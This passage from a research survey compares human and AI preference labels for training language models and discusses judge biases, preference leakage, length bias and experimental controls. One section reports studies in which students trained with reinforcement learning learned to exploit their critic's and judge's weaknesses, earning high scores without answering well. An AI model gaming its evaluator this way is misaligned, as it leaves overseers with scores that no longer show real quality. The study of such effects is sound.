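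Two further results make it less likely that UltraFeedback leads because its pairs contain better text. Ivison and colleagues compared UltraFeedback with an equally large sample of HH-RLHF using PPO, in which the student learns from its own responses. UltraFeedback led by 4.3 points with PPO and by 3.2 with DPO, so its advantage doesn't depend on the student copying the pairs. They also built three sets of 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs, one each from strong, middling and weak models. Students trained on these sets averaged 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, respectively.

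Ivison and colleagues conclude from the second result that GPT-4's choices matter more than the strength of the models that wrote the responses. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that improving the chosen responses helps a great deal, but sorting the models by strength also narrows the gap between chosen and rejected responses. GPT-4's average scores for the models in the strong group range only from 4.12 to 4.50, so better text may have offset the loss of contrast.

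They also found that datasets with a separate rating for each aspect of a response, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, tended to do better than those with one overall judgement. HelpSteer, which has human aspect ratings, matched HH-RLHF with about a seventeenth as many pairs. The best-controlled evidence comes from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 gave both kinds of score to the same responses and the aspect scores led to a result 0.7 points higher. The difference is small and comes from single runs, but it suggests that some of the apparent advantage of AI labels could come from rating each aspect separately, which people can also do.

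A newer comparison, *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), has the same limitation. The researchers trained two students on five datasets with identical settings. UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled, raised the students' average scores by 1.3 and 1.8 points, while HelpSteer, which humans labeled, raised them by 0.4 and 0.5. But HelpSteer is smaller, and a language model rated 35% of its prompts as average or worse. A separate reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the choices in both datasets, so by that measure GPT-4's labels were about as questionable as the human ones.

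### Writing and judging

Sharma and colleagues conjecture that human feedback succeeds because people judge answers better than they write them, but they do not test this. Writing a detailed answer takes effort and knowledge that a paid annotator may not have, especially when a developer needs thousands of answers. The same annotator may still recognise and prefer a detailed answer.

Lee and colleagues' summarisation results fit the conjecture. Raters preferred the summaries of a student that learned first from human summaries and then from human choices to the human ones 80% of the time. But Reddit users wrote the human summaries and paid annotators made the choices, so the result doesn't show that any one group judges better than it writes. The Reddit users may simply have wanted a different kind of summary.

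InstructGPT is better evidence on this point because the same group of contractors wrote answers and ranked model outputs, and training on their rankings improved on supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with their answers. The rankings covered more prompts than the answers did, which could account for some of that gain.

Human feedback could also beat SFT if people write exactly as well as they judge. Suppose that SFT has brought the student up to the level of its human teachers, and that the quality of its answers follows a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The better of two such answers has an average quality of

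$$m + \frac{s}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx m + 0.56\,s.$$

If the annotator picks the wrong answer at random a quarter of the time, the chosen answers still average about $m + 0.28\,s$. The annotator can improve the training data by recognizing the student's better attempts, even if it cannot write an answer better than $m$. A model can do the same, which may explain why the critic that started from the same checkpoint as its student was useful.

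However, judging is not always easy for people. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had the same annotators check preference pairs under three sets of conditions and trained a reward model on the results. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks.

| What the annotators had | Reward model's average | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
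| The same, plus guidelines for each pair | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The same, plus search engines, AI assistants and a strict protocol | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The annotators worked on a different sample of pairs each time, and reward models trained on the three unchecked samples had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from unaided judgement could be due to chance. People found it much easier to judge the comparisons correctly with tools, some of which were language models. Liu and colleagues call these tool-assisted labels human because a person made the final decision, but Sharma and colleagues had unaided human judgements in mind.

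None of these studies tests the conjecture directly. In a direct test, the same people would write answers to some prompts and compare a student's answers to those prompts with one another. Researchers would then train one student on the written answers and another on the comparisons.

### Mixing human and AI labels

Recent work has paid more attention to combining the two kinds of label than to choosing between them. The case for doing so depends on the difference between noise and bias. Let $g$ be the probability that a person prefers the first of two responses, and $\tilde g$ the probability that an AI critic does. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between $\tilde g$ and $g$. Noise is different. If annotators record the wrong choice at random with probability $\varepsilon$, the first response wins with probability

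$$(1-\varepsilon)\,g + \varepsilon\,(1-g) = \tfrac12 + (1-2\varepsilon)\big(g-\tfrac12\big).$$

For any $\varepsilon$ below ½, this is on the same side of ½ as $g$, so enough noisy labels will still identify the right response. If a critic's bias puts $\tilde g$ on the wrong side of ½ for some kind of response, more AI labels only make the reward model more confident in the wrong ranking. A small number of human labels could correct this if they cover the pairs that the critic gets wrong.

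Lee and colleagues found that combining human and AI labels for summaries did not help. Raters preferred the student to the SFT student 71% of the time when its reward model was trained on both sets, and 74% of the time when it was trained on human labels alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the AI labels would have repeated what the human labels already showed, and the rest would have added the critic's bias.

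Liu and colleagues had models and people check the same pool of public preference pairs. Adding pairs that had passed a check by models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while adding pairs that had passed a check by people raised it by 2.3. When the models first saw similar pairs that people had labelled, the gain from their check rose by 0.9 points. The team used this method to build a dataset of 26 million pairs from a much smaller set of human labels.

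This is the strongest recent result in favour of human labels, but it has two weaknesses as a comparison of labellers. The annotators could search the web and have code run for them, and the paper describes no such help for the models. The scores are also for reward models, and Lee and colleagues found that a more accurate reward model can produce a worse student.

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) direct human effort to the pairs that a language model is most likely to have mislabelled. The language model first labels every pair, and the team trains a reward model on those labels. They then sort the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores agree with the AI label. They keep the label where agreement is strong and flip it, without human review, where the reward model gives a much higher score to the response that the label rejected. People label pairs from the uncertain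 region in between, and the team trains a new reward model and repeats the process.

On HH-RLHF and the Reddit summaries, Xu and colleagues matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human work. Similarly, Tao and Li's small critic did nearly as well as full human labelling after training on only a sixteenth of the human labels. Much of the information in these datasets' human labels therefore seems learnable from a small sample.

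Xu and colleagues also report that students trained on their mixed labels did better than students trained on human labels alone. The gain probably came from removing noise, since the method favours labels that fit a consistent pattern and corrects those that don't. Annotators agreed with each other on only 73–77% of pairs in the Reddit summary dataset, so there was plenty of noise to remove. The gain can't have come from the AI labels being closer to human opinion. Filtering the human labels in the same way, without any AI labels, would show whether the gain came from the mixture or from the filtering.

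## When the judge is related to the teacher

A judge that took part in training can bias the final scores in two ways. If it wrote the SFT answers, it may prefer a student that writes as it does, which favours SFT. If it labelled the preference pairs, training has pushed the student towards its tastes, which favours feedback. Let $D$ be the true advantage of feedback over SFT, $c$ the extra score that a student gets because the judge was also its critic, and $t$ the extra score that a student gets because the judge was also its teacher. The measured advantage is

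$$\hat D = D + c - t.$$

When one model does all three jobs, its scores alone can't show whether $c$ or $t$ is larger.

### One model as critic and judge

Sharma and colleagues used the same model and prompt template to label training pairs and to score the finished students. They wanted to avoid overoptimisation, in which a student keeps improving by the critic's standard while getting worse by the judge's. They argue that this choice should help feedback training, because DPO trains directly for the preferences that AlpacaEval then measures. They therefore found it surprising that SFT did as well or better.

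Their argument accounts for $c$ but not $t$. GPT-4 may have given students higher scores for sounding like GPT-4. The direction of the combined bias depends on which students are compared.

| Comparison, with GPT-4 as judge | Judge as teacher | Judge as critic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 SFT against GPT-4 SFT | Favours GPT-4 SFT | No effect |
| GPT-3.5 SFT against GPT-3.5 SFT + GPT-4 feedback | No effect | Favours feedback |
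| GPT-3.5 SFT + GPT-4 feedback against GPT-4 SFT | Favours GPT-4 SFT | Favours feedback |
| GPT-4 SFT against GPT-4 SFT + GPT-4 feedback | Roughly equal | Favours feedback |

The result in the last row is the safest, because both students had learned from GPT-4's text and the one that had also trained on the judge's preferences did no better. The third row is much harder to interpret. Repeating the experiment with Claude doesn't resolve the difficulty, because Claude was then the teacher, critic and judge too. Having Claude score the students that GPT-4 had trained would have been an easy check, but the main results don't include one.

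### Preference leakage

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much judges favour student models trained on data those judges generated. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The researchers used SFT to train a separate copy of a base model on each set of answers, then compared the students in pairs, with each student's teacher as a judge.

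Let $a$ be the first student's win rate according to its own teacher, and $b$ its win rate according to the other student's teacher. If ties count as half a win, the team's leakage score simplifies to

$$\frac{a-b}{(a+b)(2-a-b)}.$$

This equals $a-b$ when the two judges' verdicts average to a draw. For the Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%, which would mean each judge gave its own student about 62% of the wins. The team then varied how the judge was related to the training data.

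| Connection | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the SFT answers | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's family and series wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from the judge's family but another series wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge labelled pairs for DPO | 5.2% |

The first and last rows are rough measurements of $t$ and $c$, and $t$ is more than four times as large. Sharma and colleagues assumed the opposite about their design.

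These scores give a rough idea of how much the bias could have affected their result. On AlpacaEval alone, the leakage score was 18.4% for SFT and 2.7% for DPO. If the two judges were equally biased, each raised its student's score on the Bradley–Terry scale by 0.37 after SFT and 0.05 after DPO. Subtracting the difference of 0.32 from the score of a student with a win rate of 77% or 80% lowers the win rate to about 71% or 74%. This correction of about six points would remove most or all of GPT-4 SFT's lead over GPT-4 feedback for Mistral 7B, which was about 6 or 9 points.

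The two judges may not have been equally biased, however. The leakage score was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama but high for both pairs that included Gemini. If each pair's score is the sum of two separate biases, nearly all the bias on AlpacaEval came from Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may instead have similar preferences, so that each also favours the other's student. The correction for GPT-4 could plausibly be anything from zero to about six points. Even the larger bias after SFT would leave about two-thirds of the 20 or so points that Mistral 7B gained from a better teacher.

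The bias doesn't seem to depend on the judge recognising its own student's answers. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify those answers, the judges did no better than chance. But a small classifier could identify which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of their teachers. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as maths problems.

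### Judges and their own answers

It is hard to measure self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, because a strong model's answers may really be better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how to separate the two for model families. They collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open models, and no model judged its own answers. They write the average support that judge family $j$ gives to answers from family $c$ as

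$$P(j,c) = \tfrac12 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}.$$

Here $b_c$ is how well family $c$'s answers do across all the judges, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support they get from judge $j$. Comparing a judge's support for its own family $f$ with its support for the other three gives $\tfrac43(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$, which mixes quality with bias. Comparing that judge's support for family $f$ with the other judges' support for the same family gives $\tfrac43\gamma_{ff}$, which contains only the bias.

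Qwen seemed to favour its own family by 16 points under the first method, while Yi seemed to have no bias. Under the second method, both had a bias of 7.6 points, and the four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. The bias remained after Awuni and colleagues controlled for answer length and for blind human judgements of quality. The second method needs several judges for the same answers, so a study with one judge can't show whether a student scored well because its answers were good or because the judge favoured it.

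The newest models still favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. The difference ranged from 0.32 for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revealing the models' names reduced the average by only 0.09, so hiding them does little to prevent the bias. The doctors' review of the answers was unfinished, so it is unclear whether a judge or its peers ranked an answer more accurately.

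Some models favour other models' answers over their own. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had rated as about equally good. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models', and three showed little bias. However, a model whose answers GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro overrate would look biased against itself. Having strongly biased judges choose the better answer on each of five aspects separately reduced their bias by 31.5% on average.

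Familiar wording may explain much of the effect. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave tokens in their own family's answers about twice the probability of tokens in other answers. Adjusting for this reduced the family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove familiarity caused the effect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge sets of story constraints chosen from a common list, so the sets didn't reflect any model's writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had chosen each set. SFT on a model's answers teaches the wording that the model finds familiar, while training on its labels alone teaches much less of it. This could explain why leakage is so much larger after SFT.

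### Students that learn to please the critic

The bias towards feedback can also become large if training goes on long enough. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small critics to reproduce the scores of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They then used these critics to train students with reinforcement learning, and had gpt-oss-120b judge the students.

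When critics gave scores without reasoning first, their students' scores from them kept rising while the scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. If the critic had also been the judge, the students would have appeared to improve steadily. Critics that reasoned first produced students that gpt-oss-120b rated highly, but those students had learned to exploit weaknesses in the judge instead of answering well. The same behaviour earned high scores from GPT-4.1 on a separate test, so a new judge doesn't always reveal that a student has learned to get high scores from its critic without answering well.

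Liu and colleagues trained the student for up to 1,200 steps on responses it generated during training, which gave it many chances to find such weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues mostly used short DPO runs on fixed pairs, so $c$ was probably smaller in their experiments.

*Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) found a similar problem in search ranking. A model trained directly on one judge's labels scored 0.577 for ranking quality when a separate judge evaluated it, while a smaller model distilled from it scored 0.771. The paper suggests that the larger model had learned the first judge's quirks and that the smaller one was less able to copy them.

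### Answer length

Length bias can favour either method, since both a strong teacher's answers and preference training can make a student write more. Recent estimates of how serious it is differ. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found a correlation of less than 0.011 between difference in length and verdict, but it used only one grading prompt. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 positions higher on average, but a longer answer to a doctor may also cover more of what matters.

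*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from completeness by comparing original answers with expanded and shortened versions. Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and Llama preferred the expanded version, with bias scores from 0.24 to 0.44, where zero means no preference. Claude slightly preferred the original, with a score of −0.12. All four usually recognised when a shortened answer had left something out, so a judge can prefer longer answers and still pay attention to quality.

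The judge's ability seems to matter. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared 15 judges in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* and found a strong preference for wordy answers in several cheap models but little or none in most of the leading ones. When the content was equal, GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate answer every time.

They also show why it is difficult to correct for length. Suppose answer $i$ has quality $\theta_i$ and length $x_i$, and the judge compares values of $\theta_i + \lambda x_i$, where $\lambda$ is the length bias. For any number $\delta$,

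$$(\theta_i + \delta x_i) + (\lambda-\delta)x_i = \theta_i + \lambda x_i.$$

The same verdicts could therefore come from a judge with a strong length bias or from one with none, depending on how much the answers differ in quality. More comparisons don't resolve this ambiguity. AlpacaEval's length control avoids this particular problem by estimating one quality for each model from many answers of different lengths, but it still has to assume that a model's longer answers aren't better for other reasons.

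The correction can help or hurt. On pairs designed to make a worse answer look attractive, Xu and colleagues used human labels to fit a correction for length and formatting, which raised agreement with people from 58% to 86%. On a set of summaries where longer ones were better, correcting for length made it harder to find the best summaries. A more reliable method is to measure the length bias directly by writing the same content at two lengths and having the judge compare the versions. Researchers can test a judge this way, but they can't apply the method to a student's answers without rewriting them.

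### The false promise of imitation

People can also mistake a teacher's style for its ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. About 70 crowd workers then made blind comparisons between the students' answers and ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

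Tests of ability gave a very different result. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, a 13B model's score fell from 20 to 15 after training on general ChatGPT conversations, while ChatGPT scored 31. But the student's style had become much closer to ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, the student up to 81%, and a second answer from ChatGPT 83%. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', so adding human raters would not have exposed the problem.

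Gudibande and colleagues also found that narrow imitation worked. Training the 13B model on 6,000 synthetic questions and answers like those in the test raised its score from 20 to 27. They were pessimistic about copying a much stronger model across every subject with a fairly small amount of data.

Later results show that imitation can transfer much more than style. Su and colleagues trained a student on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions, and it scored 73.5 on AIME 2024. A judge's stylistic preferences cannot explain that score. The student started from a far better base model than the 2023 students did, and its training data contained long solutions to the kind of problem in the test, so the result fits the earlier success with narrow imitation.

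Distillation still has limits on such tests. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved reasoning more than distillation did for base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Distillation helped the smallest model on only one of the three question sets the paper discusses. The general 2023 warning about weak base models may therefore still hold, but its claim that imitation gives little beyond style is out of date for reasoning tasks.

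### Which checks help

Using a judge unrelated to the teacher and critic removes the most direct source of bias. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a study of distillation into small models, used three judges from model families other than the teacher's and the student's, for example. It also hid which model had written each answer and graded summaries against the original article instead of the teacher's summary. It counted a finding as reliable only if it held for each judge separately.

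It can be hard to tell whether a judge is unrelated to the teacher, because developers rarely disclose all their training data. Two companies' models may have learned from the same third model. A larger panel of judges doesn't solve this, since averaging reduces errors that differ between judges but leaves the errors they share. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority voting was unreliable for this reason. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges' ratings of wordiness correlated with length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings.

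Blind human raters, like those Lee and colleagues used, are not related to any of the models. But they may still reward a confident style, and they need time and knowledge to notice factual mistakes. Expert raters can reduce this problem at a higher cost. Length control is worth adding to either kind of evaluation, ideally with the uncorrected score alongside it, but it does not correct for tone or formatting and can penalise useful detail.

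Tests with checkable answers don't depend on the judge's taste, so they are the best protection against mistaking style for ability. But they are little use for assessing open-ended writing, where most of the dispute over AI feedback began. They also don't remove the stronger-teacher confound. A student may score higher in maths because its teacher was better at maths, regardless of which feedback method was used.

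## How to design a comparison that controls for the teacher

The right control depends on whether the study is meant to measure the effect of the label's source, the training method or access to a strong model. For the label's source, only the labeller should change. A weak SFT teacher doesn't bias that comparison, because both students have the same one. The effect of the training method is $S_{\text{pref}} - S_{\text{strong}}$, so the control is SFT on the critic's own answers. Measuring the effect of access to a strong model requires a run with a weaker model in the same role, whether critic or teacher.

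### The training runs

A study that wanted to measure all three effects would need the following runs.

| Run | What its score helps to show |
|---|---|
| SFT on weak or human responses | The starting point, $S_{\text{weak}}$ |
| SFT on the critic's own responses | How much imitation of the same strong model would gain |
| Human labels and AI labels on the same pairs (two runs) | Whether the source of the labels matters |
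| Preference training with a critic no stronger than the student | Whether the gain needs a strong critic |
| SFT on the chosen responses alone | Whether the rejected responses add anything |
| Preference training with reversed or random labels | Whether the gain depends on the labels at all |

SFT on the chosen responses can substitute for SFT on the critic's responses only if the critic wrote most of the chosen responses, which was not the case for Zephyr.

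The weak critic that best controls for the teacher is the student's own starting checkpoint, as in one of the runs by Lee and colleagues, because the student would learn nothing new from SFT on that checkpoint's answers. Size alone doesn't reliably indicate a critic's strength, since even Tao and Li's very small critic had learned from human labels.

Random labels give the chosen and rejected responses the same distribution. The ratio of the two distributions in the formula for DPO's best policy is then 1, so the best policy is the reference model. Any gain that remains with random labels must be a side effect of training. Reversed labels are a stronger test because they should make the student worse.

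Neither control separates the effect of the critic's judgement from the effect of the text when a stronger model wrote one response in every pair. Randomising the labels removes the critic's judgement, but it also removes the preference for the stronger model's writing. A better control for such data is to always choose the stronger model's response, regardless of the critic's label. If training on those choices works as well as training on the critic's, the critic's judgement added nothing. Geng and colleagues ran this check when they compared GPT-4o's labels with their size rule. Sharma and colleagues could have used it on the pairs that contained GPT-4's answers.

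The runs also need to start from the same checkpoint. In Sharma and colleagues' design, adding feedback also meant removing nine-tenths of the SFT data. A cleaner design would train one checkpoint by SFT on part of the prompts, copy it, and use the remaining prompts for more SFT in one copy and preference training in the other.

The share of training examples used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) affects how well a model performs. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, trained models on 100 to 20,000 examples and varied that share from none to all. On three of their four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three-quarters used for SFT. A study that tries only one split could therefore misjudge a method badly.

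### A worked example

The scores in this example are invented win rates. Two copies of a base model train by SFT on a weak teacher's answers, and two more on a strong teacher's. One copy from each pair then continues SFT on its teacher's answers to new prompts. The other generates two responses to each of those prompts and trains on a strong critic's labels.

| | More SFT | Strong feedback |
|---|---|---|
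| Weak teacher | 60 | 70 |
| Strong teacher | 72 | 74 |

Feedback adds $70 - 60 = 10$ points after the weak teacher and $74 - 72 = 2$ after the strong one. The strong teacher adds $72 - 60 = 12$ points without feedback and $74 - 70 = 4$ with it. The interaction measures how far the effect of feedback depends on the teacher:

$$(74-72) - (70-60) = -8.$$

If feedback taught something that no teacher's answers could, the last cell would be near 82 and the interaction near zero.

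A team that ran only the top row would report a 10-point gain from feedback. In the earlier decomposition, that gain is $10 = -2 + 12$. The whole improvement came from access to the strong model, and the student would have scored two points higher by imitating that model. Averaging the two rows doesn't help much, because the average effect of six points matches neither student's effect.

A gain can also shrink because of the scale, since a win rate has less room to rise near 100%. Measuring gains in log-odds corrects for this. On that scale, a rise from 90% to 93.3% would equal the top row's gain from feedback, which is 0.44. The bottom row's gain is only 0.10, so the interaction here is more than a ceiling effect.

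An interaction is harder to measure than a simple difference because it combines the errors of four scores instead of two. On a test with 805 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the interaction has one of about 3.2. The interaction's 95% interval runs from −14 to −2, so this team could say that feedback helped less after a strong teacher. The two-point gain after the strong teacher has an interval from −2.5 to 6.5, so the team could not say whether feedback still helped there.

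A third column could test the effect of the critic's strength by having the weak teacher also give the feedback. Sharma and colleagues did not run this combination.

### What labels and answers cost

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label costs less than a tenth as much as a human one. They labelled with PaLM 2 but used GPT-4's prices from 2023, which were $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens. Each label took two passes, one for each order of the summaries, with 830 tokens of input and 61 of reasoning:

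$$2\,(830 \times 0.00003 + 61 \times 0.00006) \approx \$0.06.$$

The human labeling cost is based on Google Cloud's price of about $0.11 per 50 words. A post with two summaries averaged 304 words, which comes to $0.67. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the model.

Other estimates differ widely. *HRLAIF* (2024) gives prices for ranking nine responses to one prompt, with three people labelling each pair. Liu and colleagues report what they paid for their own annotations, which took between ten seconds and five minutes each. Lambert gives general figures for 2026. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues divide the cost of an older crowdworker project by the number of samples it produced, and calculate the cost of using models by adding up the price of every token.

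| Source | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| *HRLAIF* (per prompt) | about ¥150 | ¥0.32 to ¥0.35 |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | – | $0.0011 |
| Liu and colleagues | $0.10 to $0.70 | – |
| Lambert | $1 to more than $10 | under $0.01 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | $1.30 | $0.010 to $0.019, including the responses |

GPT-4o's labels for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000, or roughly four cents per pair in the final mix. Human labels for the same 271,409 pairs would have cost about $180,000 at Lee and colleagues' price, or $350,000 at Banerjee and colleagues' price. According to Lambert, a fairly small contract for human preference data costs about $500,000.

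### Why comparing can cost a model more than writing

People usually find comparing answers easier than writing them, but published prices differ only modestly. Raghavendra and colleagues cite $0.50 to $1.00 for a written example and $0.67 for a comparison. The price for written examples dates from 2021, however, and long expert answers would cost far more.

For a model, the balance depends on the price of reading two responses compared with the price of writing one. Let $P$ be the length of the prompt, $R$ the length of each response, $a$ the price of an input token and $b$ the price of an output token. Ignoring the labelling instructions, the costs are

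$$\text{answer: } aP + bR, \qquad \text{one-word label: } a(P + 2R).$$

The label is cheaper only if $b > 2a$. At the GPT-4 prices above, $b$ was $2a$, so the two cost the same. Reading the pair in both orders or reasoning before choosing makes the label more expensive. At those prices, writing a Reddit summary would have cost about 1.5 cents, a quarter of the price of Lee and colleagues' label.

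In an extreme case from Banerjee and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the helpfulness conversations, including both responses, for $15.56. Having Qwen3-32B vote 32 times on each of about 106,000 pairs then cost $1,052.67. Even one vote per pair would have cost about $33, partly because the labelling model was larger and wrote nearly 400 tokens per vote.

A response can also cost more than a label. When Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o for school maths, a response cost $0.0023 and a label $0.0011. A study should therefore report its own prices instead of assuming which kind of data is cheaper.

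### Matching prompts, tokens and money

Suppose that one student learns by SFT from $n$ answers and another learns from $m$ preference pairs. An answer costs $c_r$, a label costs $c_l$, and $k$ of the two responses in each pair come from a paid model. If all responses are equally long and each run makes one pass over its data, a fair match requires

- $m = n$ for the same number of prompts,
- $m = n/2$ for the same number of response tokens,
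- $m = n\,c_r/(c_l + k\,c_r)$ for the same amount of money.

The first two conditions conflict. With $n = 10{,}000$, matching prompts takes 10,000 pairs and matching tokens takes 5,000. At Raghavendra and colleagues' prices, matching cost takes about 20,900 pairs if the student writes both responses and 6,800 if GPT-4o writes one. Doubling the SFT epochs would match both prompts and tokens, but the student would see every answer twice, which helps less than seeing new text.

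What to match depends on the effect being measured. A comparison of labels should use identical pairs, which also matches prompts and tokens and leaves only spending unmatched. A comparison of methods should use the same prompts and include a second SFT run that matches the number of tokens used in preference training. If preference training beats both SFT runs, the extra tokens can't explain its lead. Matching spending suits a developer deciding what to buy.

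Banerjee and colleagues matched human and synthetic data by cost. They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by SFT on the chosen responses and then DPO. At every shared budget from $100 to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. On helpfulness, human data beat the best synthetic result only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. On summarisation, human data never matched the best synthetic result.

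Comparing equal budgets is useful to a buyer, but it is weak evidence about whether AI labels are better, because $1,000 bought 769 human-labelled pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones. The responses also came from different writers. Tülu 3's 8B SFT model wrote the synthetic ones, and it had learned from GPT-4o's answers, so a stronger teacher indirectly influenced the comparison. Having people label a sample of the synthetic pairs would have separated the effect of the labels from the effect of the text.

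The result also depends on the assumed price of human data. Banerjee and colleagues checked prices from $1.00 to $1.60 per pair. At $0.10 per pair, the lowest price that Liu and colleagues report, the 10,000 pairs in the $13,000 budget would have cost $1,000, and human data would have done better on helpfulness for two models at an equal budget.

The total cost also includes training. Raghavendra and colleagues leave out training costs because they were small next to the cost of human data. That is reasonable when labels cost a dollar each, but 10,000 labels from GPT-4o cost them about $11, and a few hours on a rented GPU server can cost more than that.

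### Matching the tuning effort

Runs that use the same settings can still differ in how well they are tuned. Banerjee and colleagues used one learning rate per stage, two epochs and batches of 16 throughout. A student trained on 76 examples therefore received about ten updates in each stage, while one trained on 98,000 examples received more than 12,000. Stopping so early could account for some of the weakness of small human datasets.

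A fairer rule gives each method the same number of trials and checkpoints to choose from. Even this slightly disadvantages DPO, because its trials must cover $\beta$ as well as the learning rate. If the best setting lies at the edge of the range, researchers should widen the range. They should also choose settings on one set of questions and report scores on another, since the best of many noisy scores overestimates true performance on average.

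### Repeated runs and confidence intervals

Two runs that differ only in their random seed can give quite different scores. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports five runs each of plain DPO and its variants on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Plain DPO averaged 49.8% on GSM8K, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Reporting the best of its five runs instead of the average would have raised its score by about 2.6 points.

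The ORPO variant beat plain DPO by 4.1 points (p = 0.013), but the difference was not significant at the paper's threshold of 0.0026, which corrects for multiple comparisons. In 12 of the 20 variants, the final training loss was identical in all five runs, so it also helps to check that changing the seed changes the training.

If $s$ is the standard deviation between runs, $k$ the number of runs and $q$ the standard error due to the limited number of questions, the standard error of an average score is roughly

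$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{k} + q^2}.$$

With $s = 2.3$ and $q = 1.6$, the standard error is 2.8 points for one run and 1.9 for five. Getting it below 1.6 requires more questions, no matter how many runs are added. An interval based only on resampling the questions leaves out $s$, the variation between runs.

Pairing the runs can make the comparison much less noisy. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, the MuSiQue scores of two methods varied by 3.0 to 3.3 points across three seeds, but the difference between the methods had a standard deviation of 0.4. Both methods combined the same trained components, so their errors mostly cancelled. SFT and DPO runs will share less, but starting both from the same checkpoint and using the same order of prompts should still remove some of the noise.

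Pairing could greatly reduce the number of runs needed. If the standard deviation is 2.3 points, a study would need about 21 unpaired runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference. If pairing reduced the standard deviation of the difference to one point, about five pairs would be enough.

Two runs are too few to give a useful range. Banerjee and colleagues report the minimum and maximum of two seeds, a range that has only a 50% chance of containing the median result.

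### Disclosing every model's role

A reader can check for a stronger-teacher confound only if the paper names the exact version of every model that influenced the data. These include the models that wrote the SFT answers and both responses in each pair, the critic, the judge, and any model used to filter prompts or choose which checkpoint to keep. Sharma and colleagues give dated versions of their models, such as gpt-4-0314, but the Tülu 2 paper does not specify which version of ChatGPT wrote its largest source of SFT data. Open-weight models make this easier because the developer can't change them halfway through a study.

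The training history of the models that wrote the responses also matters. If an 8B model was trained on GPT-4o's answers, describing it only as "an 8B model" leaves out the important fact.

Researchers should take the same care with human data. One of the human datasets Banerjee and colleagues used, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, contains preferences inferred from Reddit scores. Students trained on it performed worse than the untrained base model in all three model families. Annotators may also use AI assistants, as Liu and colleagues' did. A paper should therefore report who made the choices, what instructions they had and which tools they used. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

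### Controls in the main studies

No study in the table below used all the controls. Only Sharma et al. and Geng et al. trained a student to imitate a much stronger model, and neither compared human and AI labels. Both Lee et al. and Tao and Li compared the labels but did not train a student to imitate a stronger model. The studies therefore measured the effects of label source and training method on different students, trained on different data.

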